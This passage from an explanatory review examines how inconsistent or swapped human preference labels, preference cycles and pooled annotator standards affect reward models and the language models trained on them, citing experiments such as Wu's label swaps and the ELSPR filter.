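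Wu then used language models to code what people had written, and checked the results by hand.

| Written explanation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to fit either reply in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

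Such cases are good evidence that people can justify a choice they didn't make, but they account for only about a fifth of the swaps. In a third of the swaps, people defended the reply they had chosen, even though the page showed a different one. They seem to have remembered what they liked, but they either didn't read the page closely or didn't think the mistake worth mentioning. Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

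Poor memory and trust in the interface could explain many of the other cases. Participants read a series of unfamiliar texts, and the second reply disappeared before they had to explain their choice. The page identified one reply as the one they had chosen, and most people have no reason to suspect that a website would deliberately get that wrong. Someone could have a firm preference, forget which text had which wording, and believe what the page showed.

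Wu's experiment also didn't ask people to choose again, so it doesn't measure whether their preferences were stable. That would require showing both replies a second time after the swap. Wu cites studies in which people's later choices of faces moved towards the ones they had been told they preferred, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. These results support the idea that preferences are constructed much more directly than people's failure to notice a swap does.

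The 91% doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation the software records the choice when the annotator clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards. It does suggest that asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices is a weak way to catch mistakes. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants saw a window asking them to confirm each choice of patient, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. They may have rarely clicked on the wrong patient, or they may have confirmed whatever the window showed.

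Wu's participants agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, but those labels came from different people. This doesn't show that people change their own answers, since both groups might have answered the same way if asked again.

### Which explanation fits the results

Only the studies that repeated the same choice give directly comparable rates. The table below converts the kidney results into the chance that a person gives the same answer twice.

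| Choice | Time between answers | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy kidney cases (Boerstler and colleagues) | Up to two weeks | 98–99% |
| Controversial kidney cases (Boerstler and colleagues) | Up to two weeks | 80% |
| Six kidney cases of varying difficulty (Keswani and colleagues) | Up to two weeks | 68–89% |
| AI replies (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Three days | 68% |

By these figures, people change their preferences between AI replies about as often as they change their choices in the hardest kidney cases. The comparison is rough because the AI figure comes from ten people and counts a second answer of "about the same" as a change.

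The contrast between easy and difficult cases fits random error well. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it rises with difficulty, but Thurstone's model predicts this rise, since small fluctuations matter most when two options are close together. Slower answers on close calls are also unsurprising. Neither finding rules out constructed preferences, because someone weighing conflicting considerations also has more to construct.

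Random error around a fixed ranking is a weaker explanation when choices drift over time. The drift in Keswani and colleagues' data is weak, and fatigue could explain some of it, but it suggests that some people's rankings change. Averaging those people's answers from different weeks would produce a ranking they may never have held.

Shifts in one direction after a change in wording or display are also hard to explain as random error. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes of this kind shifted annotators' preferences. The PluriHarms results suggest the same, but exact repeats of the questions are needed to support them. The clearest evidence for constructed preferences is still Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment with gambles, which included such repeats.

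## What inconsistent preferences do to the trained model

When people repeat difficult comparisons a few days later, they change roughly a fifth to a third of their answers. If those changes are random, a reward model trained on thousands of labels should still learn which replies people prefer. Researchers can test this by deliberately corrupting a set of labels and training on the result.

### Swapping labels

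Wu, whose participants rarely objected when shown a reply they had rejected, also ran a test of this kind. Wu took the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset and swapped the winner and loser in some of them at random. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, fell much more slowly. These are the results for the smaller model:

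| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Verdicts that differ from the undamaged model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably miss a 10% error rate. Statistical tests can detect it, but they require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples, but it was only discovered months after release, when someone inspected the data by hand.

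The halved gap sounds worse than it is. If people choose A over B with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of labels is swapped at random, A wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

Suppose $p$ is 90%. Swapping 19% of the labels lowers it to 75%, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and the log-odds from 2.2 to 1.1. This halves the gap in scores, but A stays ahead as long as $s$ is below one half. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model would restore much of the lost effect. More labels also help. If 30% of labels are randomly swapped, a developer needs about six times as many to get the same precision on close pairs.

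The changed verdicts are better evidence of harm, although even two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points would differ on some verdicts.

Wu also tested the damaged reward models by having them select replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each damaged reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the undamaged reward model scored the pick. The benefit of choosing from 64 replies shrank as the damage increased and disappeared at 50%, as we should expect, because labels swapped half the time carry no information about which reply was preferred. The damaged model's own score for its pick kept rising as it chose from more replies, but this happens with any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who tracks only that score will see it rise whether or not the replies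 get better. At 50% damage, the scores tended to rise with reply length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on graded comparisons, found similar resilience. It replaced labels with random ones, which get the direction of the preference right about half the time by chance. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 72% with three-quarters random and 53% with all of them random.

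### Why random swaps are a poor stand-in

Real annotation errors cluster on close calls, where Wu found that reversed labels do more damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps in score left the signal largely intact and changed 23% of the smaller model's verdicts. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of verdicts, almost as many as reversing a random 50% of pairs. But Wu reversed all of those close calls, whereas an annotator who couldn't decide would guess and get about half of them right. The experiment therefore resembles a shared bias, such as always picking the longer of two similar replies, more than indecision.

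Real errors can also favour one side. Suppose 70% of people would choose an accurate reply over a confident but wrong one. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, the accurate reply's share falls to 58%, which is still a majority. If instead the confident tone sways 30% of the people who would have chosen accuracy, and nobody moves the other way, the share falls to 49%. The majority then reverses even though only 21% of the labels have changed.

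It is also unclear how many errors the original labels contained. Wu estimates 10% to 15%, citing agreement of about 63% between researchers and annotators. If both groups made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the labels in the same dataset as noise. Disagreement is counted as error in all three figures. Wu's 16.3% is in addition to the errors already in the labels, so it isn't the total error rate that a reward model tolerates.

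### Training without a single score

If cycles were a large part of the problem, preference models that can represent them should produce better language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the 2024 paper that represents each reply as a vector, first tested its preference model on data made of cycles. The model predicted all four sets of cyclic comparisons perfectly, while Bradley-Terry got between 50% and 63% right. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry was often close to its limit.

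The researchers constructed those cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than people, had rated each reply separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They could make a cycle by letting a different quality decide each comparison. Huang and colleagues built their test for the hybrid model from the same dataset, adding a fourth reply that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the score a model would get by recognising the best reply and guessing about the rest. It then approached 100% as the models learned the cycle. These experiments show that the methods can learn cycles, but they don't show that human data contain any.

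The advantage is smaller on ordinary data. The vector model beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench by 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters but by only 1.3 at 8 billion. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a harder version of the test, the larger vector model scored 70.1% at best, the same as Bradley-Terry, and their hybrid scored 71.0%. Small design changes moved the hybrid's score by about as much as this 0.9-point lead. For example, removing the limit on vector length lowered the score by 1.0 points in one version of the larger model and raised it by 0.6 in another.

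The 2024 paper also used its preference models to train Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results after three rounds of one training method, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. AI judges tend to favour long replies, so the length-adjusted rate estimates how often the model would win if both replies were equally long.

| Preference model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
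| 2 billion parameters, single score | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| 2 billion parameters, vectors | 45.6% | 36.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, single score | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, vectors | 41.6% | 39.5% |

The vector models won more often but produced replies 17% to 22% longer, and adjusting for length reversed the result. Across both training methods and all three rounds, the single-score models had the higher length-adjusted win rate in 10 of 12 comparisons.

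When Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with the hybrid, it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 52.2%, compared with 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 38.4% before training. However, the hybrid run also used their new schedule, which emphasises the scores before the cycles, so the 3.4-point difference from Bradley-Terry combines the effects of both changes.

Training as a game has also produced large gains, though these seem to have little to do with cycles. In experiments run in 2024 and reported in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the language model wrote five replies to a prompt, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 6 alongside a reply of its own. They then trained the model on pairs of replies with clearly different scores. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against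 GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

Each reply received one number, so the pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle. The gains must come from something else, such as training on the model's own replies or learning from GPT-4o's. Leaving out GPT-4o's replies lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, as did each of two other changes. GPT-4o was also the judge, Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and Mistral's replies grew to more than five times their original length.

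Human preference data usually contain few cycles, because a single pair of replies can't form one. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public sets of human comparisons, and reported that most prompts in their training data have only one pair. A method designed to allow cycles may still help on such data, but the benefit would come from its greater flexibility rather than from representing cycles.

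### Different standards in one score

Pooling preferences can do damage even without cycles. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, the day of the week or the task instructions.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when a reply mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then adds an average of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points. But users prefer the reply without it in 80% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives that reply a reward $\log 4 \approx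 1.39$ higher. If the two replies start out equally likely, training with $\beta = 0.5$ makes the model leave out the grant 94% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which pooling is harmless. If hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to the value of every reply, the fitted scores rank replies by their average value. This is essentially the random-error view. The Pell Grant example violates the condition because income affects the value of one reply far more than the other.

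Researchers tested the effect of inconsistent preferences using Anthropic's dataset, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. They then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
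|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on the pooled labels is a compromise that depends partly on how many labels of each kind the developer collected. If 55% of the labels on a pair favor dangerous instructions because they are helpful and 45% favor a refusal because it is harmless, the instructions rank higher, however dangerous they are.

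The last two rows show the proposed remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version is Thurstone's model with a spread learned for each reply, but the version in the table assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with the average of these scores than with an ordinary reward model. Using the score at the bottom 1% of the range cut their success by about half, because a reply that is helpful but harmful has some very low scores.

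That caution works well for jailbreaks but doesn't settle the Pell Grant case. If a reply that omits the grant scores zero for everyone, the worst outcome is the 1 point a high-income student loses by reading about it, so the cautious choice is to omit it. If omitting it counts as a loss of 10 points for a low-income student, the cautious choice is to mention it. We can't use comparisons to choose between these ways of scoring, because comparisons don't set a zero point.

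Later work often estimates how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this during training and reports better results, but also reports that larger models don't remove systematic conflicts between annotators. These methods need care when people have different standards. Low-income students would disagree with most other users about the Pell Grant, so a method that measures reliability by agreement could reduce their influence even further.

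### Removing cycles from the data

Another approach is to delete the judgements that form cycles. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, did this for the training data of an AI judge. An existing judge, Qwen2.5-Max, first compared replies from 14 language models to each question. The filter then worked as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from the losing reply to the winning one. If the verdict changes when the replies swap places, count it as a tie and draw arrows both ways.
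2. Find each group in which the arrows lead from any reply to any other.
3. Rank the replies in each group by how many arrows point to them.
4. Keep only the judgements that match this ranking.

The filter removed about 20% of the data. Yu and colleagues then trained smaller judges on the full and filtered sets and tested them on replies from seven other language models. Training on the filtered set reduced the share of replies in a circular group from 64% to 50%. Removing a random 20% of the data made little difference, so the reduction depended on which judgements the filter removed.

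These rates are far higher than the 5% to 15% that Jahan and colleagues found for AI judges, partly because they measure something different. Every reply in a long cycle counts towards the rate. A group also counts as circular if A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, as with the coffee cups that each have one more grain of sugar than the last.

The filtered judges became much more consistent, but their agreement with human majorities rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Consistency is a poor goal by itself, because a judge that always picked the longer reply would have almost no cycles in its preferences.

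The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 adds a check by human annotators. Yu and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the discarded data and 52.6% of the rest. The AI judge matched their verdicts 51.2% of the time on the discarded data and 80.6% of the time on the rest. This is good evidence that the discarded judgements were poor training material for a judge, but it doesn't show that they were errors, since people also disagree when each has a clear but different preference.

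The filter could delete the votes of a human group if it were applied to pooled human votes, though it did not do so here because the cycles came from one AI judge. In the cycle over the lease, each explanation beats one rival, so the filter would rank all three as tied and discard all three majority verdicts. In the 90-60-60 game, it would discard a 90% majority along with two 60% ones, because it counts wins but not their margins.

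*Voting with the Graph* (2025) also removes judgements that cause cycles, assuming that a correct judgement appears in few cycles. That assumption is plausible when one judge makes occasional mistakes, but it doesn't fit the lease example, where no judgement is more mistaken than the others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is less drastic. It collects more labels for prompts and replies similar to those the reward model gets wrong, filters out contradictory signals, and keeps Bradley-Terry as an approximation to preferences that may be partly cyclic.

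Developers can also keep uncertain comparisons and adjust their weight. Khorasani and colleagues learn a noise level for each prompt and combine it with annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred one response. With an added correction for length, their 8-billion-parameter model won 65% to 68% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation when another reward model scored the responses. But they warn that the learned noise level may reflect annotators' uncertainty, a hard task, an unclear prompt or faults in their method.

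A developer could find out what a filter removes by asking the same people to judge the discarded pairs again. People who had guessed would change their answers about half the time, while people with different standards would mostly repeat their answers and still disagree with one another.
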